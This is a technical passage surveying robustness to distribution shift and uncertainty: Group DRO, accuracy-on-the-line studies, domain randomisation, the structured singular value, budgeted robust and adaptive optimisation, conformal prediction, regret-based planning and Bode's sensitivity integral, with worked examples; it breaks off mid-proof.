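Naming the groups doesn't help a model that has memorised its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using three tasks with a misleading clue. They made the first dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two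 sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a clue that they contradict each other.

A network trained in the ordinary way classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the smallest groups. On new Waterbirds images it was 97.3% accurate overall but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Group DRO had limited effect because the training loss was already close to zero on every group, which left no high-loss group to give more weight. It raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI.

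The remedy was regularisation, which means preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters far more heavily than usual or stopped training early. A regularised network gets some training examples wrong, and the training goal determines which ones. With the heavy penalty, ordinary training concentrated its errors in the small groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%. Because small groups are easier to memorise, Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples, which raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

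The next table shows the results after a wider search for each method's best settings. Each cell gives average accuracy on the original mix of groups, then accuracy on the worst group. Upweighting means training the network on examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Upweighting (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
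| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upweighting, a simpler method, achieved much of the same gain on the two image tasks but failed on MultiNLI.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the mix of groups is likely to change. Suppose a share $s$ of future cases comes from the group on which the ordinary network does worst, and the rest follow the original mix. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's accuracy is then $97.0 - 33.3s$, while group DRO's is at least $93.5 - 2.1s$. Group DRO is more accurate once $s$ exceeds about 11%. On CelebA, the same calculation gives about 5%. A developer who expects smaller changes would get higher average accuracy from the ordinary network, but might still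 prefer group DRO if errors on a particular group are especially harmful.

Group DRO also requires someone to record the group of every training example and to know in advance which clue will mislead the model. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the groups don't have to be exactly right.

### Accuracy before and after a natural shift

DRO guards against the worst population in a chosen set, but the shifts that occur in deployment may be quite different. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated weather and adversarial changes, and others came from natural differences between datasets. Models that were robust to the artificial changes were often little or no more robust to the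 natural ones. Most robustness techniques had no effect on robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

Methods designed for new populations have also disappointed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that carefully run ordinary training did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before that comparison to inconsistent testing. It also reports that even methods that do very well on artificial tasks still suffer large losses on real-world data such as satellite images and tissue slides.

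Accuracy before a shift has usually been the best predictor of accuracy after it. When Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, every model did worse on them, but accuracy on the new images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones (results reproduced by Duchi). Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.1 for ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong relations for satellite images and wildlife photographs, across different model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. This pattern shows a robustness gap but no tradeoff, since the model that is best before the shift is also best after it.

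Miller and colleagues knew of exceptions, including a set of tissue slides from several hospitals on which the relation was weaker. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better before the shift did worse after it. Researchers often choose which version of a model to keep by its accuracy on familiar data. On datasets like these, researchers who do this discard the versions that would do best after the shift, so they can't discover the tradeoff.

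Models that are more accurate on the original data are often more accurate on shifted data too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse this relation. A model has to use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and its predictions can then go wrong when those features change.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracies on different parts of a population and found that misleading clues can also bend the line relating them into a curve. Developers often estimate accuracy on unlabelled data from how often two models agree. With a misleading clue present, the curve for agreement lay above the curve for accuracy, so this method would probably overestimate accuracy.

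### Reversals hidden in an average

Two papers from 2025 dispute the view, held by many researchers, that the straight line is evidence that models seldom rely on clues that fail in new places. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks don't change such clues enough to hurt a model that relies on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them.

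Suppose a model using only an animal's shape is right 90% of the time everywhere, while a model using only the background is right 95% of the time on the training population. If the background matches the animal in 92% of the new photographs, the background model is more accurate both before and after the shift. If the match falls to 85%, the shape model is more accurate. A benchmark with the 92% shift would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone who expects the match to fall below 90%.

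Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a misleading clue, and found that most of the leading benchmark datasets probably fail them. A developer who expects shifts like those in the benchmarks can still use the straight line to choose a model. The disagreement is about whether the benchmarks resemble the shifts that matter most, which is hard to settle using the benchmarks alone. The paper recommends building tests around natural upheavals, such as a pandemic.

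The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), looks for reversals inside existing test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, then used a program to search the shifted test data for examples on which models that did better before the shift tended to do worse. The table shows the largest such subset for four of the datasets, counting only subsets where the correlation between performance before the shift and performance on the subset was −0.3 or below.

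| Dataset | Shift | Examples in the subset | Share of the shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | Different demographic groups | 25,000 | about half |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistent a relation is, not how large its effect is. For example, if a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

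The search was designed to find reversals, but several checks suggest that it wouldn't find them in just any data. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had almost none, and the reversals held for models that the search hadn't used. The sketches also show that a large reversed subset doesn't always exist. But it isn't clear that the X-ray subset corresponds to a recognisable kind of patient. One category of pleural disease accounted for 68% of it, modestly more than the 61% in the whole test set.

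MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* summarises the finding as some of the best models at one hospital being the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy those patients lost, so the summary is easy to misread as a large loss for most patients. Salaudeen and colleagues also became more cautious. An early version of their abstract said the straight line is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of example, and the published version says it "can be".

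These results make overall accuracy a reasonable way to choose a model for a new population, but a poor way to check that it works for everyone in it. Robustness to one shift also may not predict robustness to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) explains that language models that do well on familiar data tend to do well on all shifted tests, so two tests can appear to measure the same kind of robustness when both mostly reflect general ability. The paper therefore subtracts the effect of familiar-data accuracy before comparing the tests.

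### Randomised simulators

Robot developers can create new environments instead of waiting to meet them. They train a policy in a simulator and change the simulated friction, masses and other settings at random from run to run, a method usually called domain randomisation. If $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the cost of policy $\pi$ when the settings are $\xi$, the developer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,[J(\pi,\xi)],$$

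where $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its settings. atomsfrontier (2026), in *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, gives the example of a humanoid robot with a slightly worn ankle joint. A policy that has practised with many kinds of joint treats the worn one as just another variation.

This training covers varied conditions, but it still optimizes for the average case, and the average depends on $p$. In the blog post *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht asks, "What's the right distribution of coefficients of friction?" A developer can often find a plausible range for friction, but the physics of a floor doesn't determine how often a robot will encounter each value.

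The choice of which changes to guard against can determine which policy performs best. Suppose a robot falls wherever friction is below 0.3 if it walks fast, but only where it is below 0.15 if it walks slowly. The penalty is 10 for a fall and 1 for the time lost by walking slowly. The simulator draws friction uniformly from one of two ranges.

| Friction range | Average cost, fast | Average cost, slow | Worst cost, fast | Worst cost, slow |
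|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.25 to 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 |

Shifting the range by 0.15 changes the policy with the best average result from slow to fast. Planning for the worst case avoids choosing frequencies, but it is just as sensitive to the ends of the range. In the first row, the range includes floors on which the robot falls at either speed, so walking fast is the best worst-case policy because the robot at least saves time before it falls.

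Developers can also search the simulator for settings in which the robot fails and train it more on those. Recht compares this with the worst-case methods that control theorists studied in the 1960s, and notes that engineers dislike robust control because its policies are conservative.

Measuring the real robot doesn't always narrow the range. Expensive robots run with built-in controllers switched on for safety, and data from a feedback loop can't separate the robot's own behaviour from the effect of its controller. Suppose a joint follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$ and its built-in controller sets $u_t = -0.5x_t$. If deviations shrink to 0.7 of their size at each step, the joint could have $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, or $a = 1.7$ and $b = 2$. No amount of data from this loop can distinguish the two pairs. But a new controller that sets $u_t = -1.4x_t$ would be stable with the first pair and unstable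 with the second.

The simulator may also omit physical effects, a problem that Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on robot learning, distinguishes from wrong values for settings such as mass and friction. Randomising the settings helps with wrong values but can't be relied on for missing effects. This fits the results for robot arms, where extra training on varied cameras didn't help with a changed control rate. Recht adds that a policy may learn quirks of the simulator, and that varying each error independently can make an unstable system look stable when the real errors depend on one another.

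Making a simulator more detailed doesn't always help. Recht mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one. The model has to be accurate where it matters to the feedback loop, and developers usually can't tell in advance where that is. In practice they deploy the robot, see what goes wrong, add it to the simulator and train again. Recht concedes that this has worked well so far. But the uncertainty set then grows mainly through failures, which is acceptable for a warehouse robot that drops a box but much less so for a vehicle carrying passengers.

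## Choosing the size and structure of an uncertainty set

A designer who knows which quantities may change still has to decide how far they can change and which can change together. Both decisions affect how conservative the design has to be. In one small example from control, changing the assumption about which errors can occur together reduces the error a system tolerates from 2 to 0.004.

### Two channels that may affect each other

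Recht gives this example in the blog post *Structured Uncertainties* (2026). Most control systems consist of many connected feedback loops. An espresso machine may have one controller for water temperature and another for water pressure, and each loop disturbs the other. Suppose that the matrix

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 250 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

describes how two such loops, once settled, respond to signals on their two channels. The engineer's model of the machine is wrong by some matrix $\Delta$. If $I + \Delta T$ has no inverse, the equation for the machine's output breaks down, and Recht calls the loop unstable. The engineer wants to know how large $\Delta$ can be before this happens.

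If the same factor multiplies every channel, then $\Delta = \delta I$ for a single number $\delta$. A matrix has no inverse when its determinant is zero, and here

$$\det(I + \delta T) = (1 + 0.5\,\delta)^2,$$

which is zero only when $\delta = -2$. The loop therefore tolerates any error smaller than 2, which seems very robust.

If the channels may affect one another, $\Delta$ can be any matrix. A single small entry is then enough:

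$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.004 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I + \Delta T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.002 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a matrix with a column of zeros has no inverse. The nominal loop amplifies signals from the second channel 250 times on their way into the first. The error leaks 0.4% of the first channel back into the second, and since 250 times 0.004 is 1, a signal can keep itself going round the loop.

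No smaller error can do this. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can scale a vector's length, and for $T$ it is about 250. If $\Delta$ scales every vector's length by less than 1/250, then $\Delta T$ shortens every vector and can't cancel the identity matrix $I$.

Other assumptions give answers in between. In the table, the size of an error means the largest error in the strength of either channel, except in the last row, where it means the largest singular value of $\Delta$.

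| Errors that can occur | Smallest error that breaks the loop |
|---|---|
| The same factor on both channels | 2 |
| A separate factor on each channel | 2 |
| Separate factors, and a leak from the first channel to the second up to a thousandth as large | 1 |
| Separate factors, and a leak up to a hundredth as large | 0.29 |
| Any matrix | 0.004 |

Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem, because the second row is no worse than the first. The direction of the leak also matters, since a leak of any size from the second channel into the first leaves the determinant at 1 and so never breaks this loop on its own.

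### The structured singular value

Doyle and Michael Safonov independently introduced a single measure that covers all these cases, according to *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014). For a matrix $M$ and a set $\mathbf{\Delta}$ of possible errors, the structured singular value is

$$\mu_{\mathbf{\Delta}}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \in \mathbf{\Delta},\; \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

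where $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$ is the largest singular value of $\Delta$. If no error in the set makes the determinant zero, $\mu$ is 0. A large $\mu$ means that a small error can break the loop. With $M = -T$, $\mu$ is 0.5 when each channel has its own factor and about 250 when $\Delta$ can be any matrix.

In a real machine, both the loop and the errors respond differently to slow and fast signals, so the engineer calculates $\mu$ at every frequency. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the loop stays stable for every error in the set of size up to 1 exactly when $\mu$ stays below 1 at all frequencies. The LQR margins discussed earlier also describe how much error the loop can tolerate, but for a set containing a single factor.

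$\mu$ is hard to compute. To be sure that a loop is safe, the engineer has to show that no combination of errors makes it unsafe, and a search that adjusts one combination step by step can stop before it finds the most harmful one. *Computational complexity of μ calculation* (1993) proves that the problem is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real numbers, such as an uncertain mass. Exact methods are therefore probably hopeless except for small systems. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) explains that a fast method for calculating $\mu$ could also be used to solve quadratic programs, a family of optimisation problems with no known fast general method.

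Engineers use bounds on $\mu$ instead. An upper bound gives an error size that is certainly safe, though perhaps conservative. A lower bound comes with a specific error that destabilizes the loop, and the engineer can inspect that error.

The standard upper bound comes from changing each channel's units. If the unit of the first channel becomes a million times larger, the entry of 250 in $T$ becomes 0.00025, and the largest singular value falls almost to 0.5. An error that multiplies each channel by its own factor is the same in any units, so the bound of 0.5 applies to it, which gives a safe size of 2. A leak between channels does depend on the units, so this method can't be used when $\Delta$ can be any matrix.

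Finding the best units is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve quickly. The bound equals $\mu$ if the error consists of at most three separate blocks, where channels mix freely within a block but not between blocks. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) extends this to five blocks when $M$ contains only real numbers. With more blocks, the bound may exceed $\mu$, which can make the design conservative.

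These results concern linear systems, but Recht cautions that a robustness problem visible in a simple linear example is unlikely to disappear in a complicated nonlinear system. A learned robot policy with many connected parts may have an equivalent of the 0.4% leak, and no one can calculate $\mu$ for such a policy.

### A budget for how much goes wrong at once

Many plans depend on a long list of uncertain numbers, such as the weights of the items in a shipment. The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which allows every number to take its worst value at the same time. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, assumed instead that only some of the numbers go wrong at once. The planner chooses a budget $\Gamma$, which is the number of coefficients that can have their largest error together, and requires

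$$\sum_i \bar w_i x_i \;+\; \max_{|S| \le \Gamma} \sum_{i \in S} \hat w_i x_i \;\le\; b .$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the planner packs item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar w_i$ is its expected weight, $\hat w_i$ is the largest error in that weight, and $b$ is the capacity. The first sum is the expected load. The second reserves room for the $\Gamma$ most harmful errors among the packed items. A budget of zero ignores uncertainty, and a budget equal to the number of items gives back the box. (A fractional budget lets one more item have part of its largest error.)

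Bertsimas and Sim tested an error budget on a knapsack problem with 200 items and a capacity of 4,000. Each item's true weight could differ by up to 10% from its expected weight, which was between 20 and 29. The best selection was worth 5,592 when they ignored the errors. Protecting against all 200 errors at once lowered the value by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 errors lowered it by only 1.5%, to 5,506, and kept the chance of exceeding the capacity to at most 0.57%.

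A budget this small is enough because independent errors mostly cancel. If every weight is randomly 10% too high or 10% too low, the total of 200 errors has a standard deviation of about 14 full errors, and 37 is more than two and a half times that. The necessary budget grows only with the square root of the number of coefficients, so with 10,000 items a budget of about 250 would give a similar guarantee, and the planner would protect against 2.5% of the errors instead of 18%. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, give a simpler bound on the chance of a violation, $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$ for $n$ coefficients, which requires only that the errors be independent, bounded and zero on average. This bound is looser, at 3.4% for the knapsack.

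The most worrying assumption behind the 0.57% figure is that the item weights vary independently. If the warehouse weighed all the items on a scale that reads 9% too low, every item would be 10% heavier than expected. The selection with a budget of 37 reserves room for only about 100 units of extra weight, so the load would exceed the capacity by roughly 7%. The 0.57% figure does not cover this case, even though every weight stays within its allowed range.

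The budget can also be too conservative. If the best plan uses only 20 of 200 items, a budget of 37 protects against errors in all 20 at once and is no better than the box. Later researchers have therefore let the budget depend on how many items the plan uses.

### Setting the size from data

Data can replace a guessed range. The oldest method is a confidence region, a set that contains the unknown quantity with a chosen probability. Suppose that a delivery company estimates the mean travel time on a road by averaging $N$ past trips. If single trips vary around the mean with a scale of $\sigma$ and extreme trips are very rare, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is wrong by no more than

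$$\gamma = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}} .$$

With 100 trips, a $\sigma$ of 10 minutes and a $\delta$ of 5%, this is 2.7 minutes. A plan that works for every mean within 2.7 minutes of the estimate then works for the true mean with at least 95% probability. It may still fail on many individual trips, because trip times vary by much more than that.

According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026), this guarantee assumes that past trips are independent and follow the same distribution as future ones, and that the company knows a valid $\sigma$. If a few trips take extremely long, or someone has corrupted part of the data, the ordinary average becomes unreliable. Better estimates exist, but their error bounds depend on how extreme the trips are or how much of the data is corrupt, which the company usually doesn't know.

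#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's single prediction into a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about how good the model is. In its simplest form, for a 90% guarantee on delivery times, the steps are these:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and keep the rest, say 99 deliveries, for calibration.
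2. Record how far the model's prediction was from the true time for each of the 99.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. In general, with $n$ calibration examples and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, take the error at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new delivery, use every time within that distance of the prediction as the uncertainty set.

If the 90th smallest error is 16 minutes and the model predicts 40, the set runs from 24 to 56 minutes. If the new delivery comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A schedule that works for every time in the set therefore works for the new delivery with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the set will then be wide.

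The method assumes exchangeability, which means the new case could have come at any position in the data without changing the probabilities. The 90% is an average over all cases. If nine in ten deliveries are in the city, the sets could contain the true time for 95% of city deliveries and only 45% of rural ones, and the average would still be 90%. A company that cares about rural customers has to calibrate on rural deliveries separately.

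#### Sets built from a model's loss

A fixed distance treats easy and hard cases alike. Bertsimas and Boucher (2025), in *From Data to Uncertainty Sets*, build the set from the loss function on which the model was trained. For a case with known features $X$ and a trained model $f$, their set is

$$\mathcal{U}(X) = \{\, y : L(y, f(X)) \le \rho \,\},$$

so it contains every outcome that would have given the model a loss of at most $\rho$. With squared error it is a ball around the prediction. With the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the true class, a $\rho$ of 3 keeps every class to which the model gives at least 5%.

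When a plan depends on several predictions, $\rho$ limits the sum of their losses and so acts as a budget of uncertainty. With $\rho$ at 3, the set allows one outcome to which the model assigned a probability of 5%, or two at 22%, but not two at 5%. If different models predict different quantities, Bertsimas and Boucher divide each loss by its average so that errors in minutes and kilograms count equally.

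Bertsimas and Boucher wanted to keep constraints from being violated, which takes more than a good average prediction. A lorry whose expected load equals its capacity is overloaded about half the time. Their set can be used with any trained model straight away, but guaranteeing the probability that a constraint holds requires separate validation data. Their sharper guarantees also require the uncertain quantities to be independent once the features are known. In experiments on artificial data, their sets needed radii up to ten times smaller than those of other methods for the same guarantee. They also report that one earlier method requires at least 240,000 validation examples to guarantee that a constraint holds 90% of the time.

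#### When the population changes

All these guarantees rely on past cases being representative of future ones. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a 90% set extends 16.4 minutes either side of the prediction. If snow doubles the standard deviation, the same set contains only 59% of the true times. If roadworks instead add 10 minutes to every trip, it contains 74%.

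Collecting more data from before the snow doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of the old error distribution more precise. If the company knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common, but only if the old data contain them. It could also protect against every population within some distance of the old one, using the reweighting or transport sets of the previous section. That requires choosing a radius, and the company can't tell from data collected before a change how large the change will be.

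### Policies that fit their set too closely

The size of the set matters more when a plan can react to events. In adaptive robust optimisation, the planner chooses a rule that sets the decision based on the observed value of the uncertain quantity. Within the uncertainty set, the best rule is never worse than the best fixed plan, because a rule can give the same decision for every observed value. Zhu and Bertsimas show that such a rule can fail outside the set in ways that a fixed plan can't.

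In their example, a producer expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods and divides each period's power between two uses. Each unit used is worth 1, and each unit of imported power costs 100. The actual supply is $2 + u_1$ in the first period and $2 + u_2$ in the second. The uncertainty set requires $|u_1| + |u_2| \le 1$, so the supply can fall a full unit short in one period but not in both.

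A fixed plan can't benefit from the limit on the total, because supply could be as low as 1 unit in either period. It can therefore use only 1 unit in each, for a total value of 2. An adaptive plan gives 1 unit to the first use and $1 + u_i$ to the second. Its value is $4 + u_1 + u_2$, which is at least 3 everywhere in the set.

If the supply in the first period falls by 1.5 units, which is outside the set, the adaptive plan's rule gives −0.5 units to the second use, which is physically impossible. The producer could still carry out the fixed plan by importing half a unit at a cost of 50. Flows can't be negative, and the fixed plan always meets this requirement, while the adaptive plan meets it only as long as $u_i$ stays above −1.

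Zhu and Bertsimas compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. To avoid it, they use a larger set for requirements that must never fail and a smaller one for those with a backup, such as imports. If the ban on negative flows has to hold for changes of up to 2 units, the best rule gives $1 + u_i/2$ to each use. Its value is still at least 3 in the original set, and its flows stay non-negative until the supply reaches zero. In general, a larger set forces the rule to respond less strongly, and a strict enough guarantee turns it into a fixed plan.

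The evidence is one toy example and a mathematical argument, with no tests on a real power system. A sensible operator would also cut the second flow to zero instead of trying to make it negative, though such a repair is harder to find when hundreds of linked decisions depend on the same rule. The advice to simulate conditions beyond the set is sound regardless. It agrees with the tests on Go programs and robot arms, where protection against known changes often did not extend to other changes.

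### Guarantees at every size

Kurtz and van Parys avoid choosing a single size for the uncertainty set. They consider predictions from deep neural networks and similar models, which are usually accurate but have no useful bound on their errors. If a planner uses the only provable error bound, the set is so large that the guarantee is worthless. Using the typical error instead gives a reasonable plan, but no guarantee when the error is larger.

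Their method, Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO), considers a family of nested sets $\mathcal{P}_\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest prediction error that the set allows. If $f(x,p)$ is the cost of plan $x$ when the uncertain quantity turns out to be $p$, the adversarial regret of the plan at size $\gamma$ is

$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma} f(x,p) \;-\; \min_{x'} \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma} f(x',p').$$

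The first term is the plan's own worst-case cost. The second is the lowest worst-case cost that any plan could have, if the planner had known $\gamma$ in advance. GARO then selects the plan with the smallest $\alpha$ for which

$$A(x,\gamma) \le \alpha\,\varphi(\gamma) \quad \text{at every size } \gamma \text{ under consideration.}$$

The planner chooses the function $\varphi$, which sets how much regret is acceptable at each size. Setting $\varphi$ to 1 limits regret to the same amount at every size.

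Three plans illustrate the method. The table gives each plan's worst-case cost at three sizes of prediction error, and the costs change steadily between those sizes.

| Largest prediction error $\gamma$ | Cheap, fragile plan | Middle plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 20 |

The fragile plan is best if the prediction is exact, costing 10 less than the cautious plan, but it costs 10 more than the cautious plan if the error can reach 2. The middle plan costs at most 4 more than the best plan for any size of uncertainty set, so GARO selects it.

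The older measure, ordinary regret, compares a plan with the best choice in hindsight for each outcome, including lucky outcomes. Minimising it can sacrifice protection against bad outcomes to do better in lucky ones. In Kurtz and van Parys's example of placing a delivery hub, the location with the lowest ordinary regret was worse than the one chosen by trusting the prediction, both when the prediction was right and at every size of error. Adversarial regret avoids this problem because it compares worst cases only with worst cases.

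GARO's guarantee at a given size can be weaker than the best possible one for that size. A planner who knew that the error would be at most 2 would choose the cautious plan in the table, with a worst-case cost of 20 instead of 22. $\alpha$ can also be large, which means that no plan does nearly as well as possible at all sizes. The planner still has to choose the largest size, the measure of distance and the function $\varphi$. So far the method covers only single-stage decisions with uncertainty in the costs but not in the constraints.

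Kurtz and van Parys tested ordinary robust optimisation on simulated knapsack problems with 50 uncertain costs. It gave its best balance of average and worst-case cost with uncertainty sets so small that they contained none of the training or test cases. With 50 costs, almost every case differs from the average in many of them at once, so it lies far outside a small set. The plans worked well, but their formal guarantees didn't cover any of the training or test cases.

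On bell-curve data, GARO gave a better balance than the other methods for most choices of $\varphi$, and tighter guarantees for the range of cases in the test. It took about six seconds per problem, while the others took about one second or less. On data with occasional extreme costs, the versions that allowed more regret at large sizes had low average costs but higher worst-case costs than most other methods. The test cases came from the same distributions as the training data, so the experiments don't show how well GARO handles distribution shift.

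### Changes that no calibration can reveal

Knowledge from outside the data can make an uncertainty set smaller. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) gives the example of a company choosing products for one of its shops. Many patterns of customer preference are consistent with the sales records, and these patterns form the uncertainty set. The company also believes that the shop's manager, who talks to customers, has chosen well. If the manager's best selection earned $21 per customer, the company can discard any pattern under which another selection would have earned far more. In a stylised example, discarding these patterns made it possible to find new selections that were guaranteed to earn more than the manager's if the manager's was already close to the best possible, and that wouldn't earn much less if it wasn't.

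Sturt's method still starts from a set supposed to contain the truth, and the manager's knowledge only removes possibilities from it. The calibration methods also start from a form someone has chosen, such as a range around a prediction or a limit on a loss, and use data to set its size. If a new kind of change occurs only after the data are collected, the data can't show that the chosen form excludes it.

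Engineers could measure the strength of each channel in a thousand espresso machines and find that the errors never exceed 0.1, far below the 2 that the loop tolerates. But if they tested the channels one at a time, they would miss any leak from one channel to the other, and a leak of 0.4% is enough to break the loop. To find it, they would have to suspect it from the machine's design or run both channels together in an experiment.

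## Tradeoffs stated as laws, with no objective to optimise

Some limits on robustness hold for every system of a given kind, whatever its designer wanted. The best known is Bode's integral, which governs how much a feedback loop must amplify some disturbances if it suppresses others. "Without optimisation" can mean three things here:

- The statement names no objective, such as a loss, cost or risk that someone wants to keep small.
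- The proof needs no optimum, so nobody has to find the best possible system and compare the others with it.
- The design method uses no optimisation, as when an engineer adjusts a controller by hand until it meets a specification. A law covers such designs if it holds however someone built the system.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues about clean and robust accuracy applies to every classifier, and its proof does not assume that the classifier is optimal. But the theorem relates two accuracies, which developers try to maximise. Bubeck and Sellke's law about smooth models is similar, since it starts from a training error, which developers try to minimise.

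### Bode's integral

The loop gain $L$ describes how a signal changes on one trip round a feedback loop, through the controller and the plant. The sensitivity function is

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

At each frequency $\omega$, $|S|$ is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. If $|S|$ is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and if $|S|$ is 2, feedback doubles it. $S$ also measures robustness. The loop is on the verge of instability when $L$ equals −1, and the distance from $L$ to −1 is $1/|S|$, so a peak of 2 in $|S|$ means a stability margin of 0.5.

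Left alone, a linear plant's deviations change over time as a mixture of terms $e^{pt}$. The numbers $p$ are its poles, and a pole with a positive real part is unstable because its term grows. Bode's integral is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_{\text{unstable}} \mathrm{Re}(p_i).$$

Hendrik Bode's own version, from 1945, covers loops without unstable poles, for which the right-hand side is zero. The equation holds under these conditions:

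- The loop is linear, doesn't change over time, and has one input and one output.
- The loop is stable once the controller is switched on.
- $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros, which means that it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies.
- The sum includes any unstable poles in the controller.

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The two areas cancel in a loop without unstable poles, but the positive area is always larger in a loop with them.

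Suppose a plant's deviations grow as $e^t$ without control, and its actuator takes about a tenth of a second to respond. With a controller gain of $k$, the loop gain is $k/((s-1)(s+10))$. The integral is $\pi$ in every row of this table.

| Gain $k$ | Slow disturbances reduced to | Suppression below (radians per second) | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2.2 | 1.26 |
| 60 | 20% | 4.5 | 1.41 |
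| 120 | 9% | 7.1 | 1.66 |

A higher gain suppresses slow disturbances better and over a wider range, but it also amplifies faster ones more and lowers the stability margin from 0.79 to 0.60. Engineers call this tradeoff between frequencies the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

The proof needs only algebra and one standard integral. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, take essentially this route:

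1. Write $L$ as a fraction $N/D$ of two polynomials, so that $S = D/(D+N)$. The roots of $D$ are the $n$ poles $p_i$ of the loop gain, and the roots of $D+N$ are the $n$ poles $q_i$ of the loop with feedback on.
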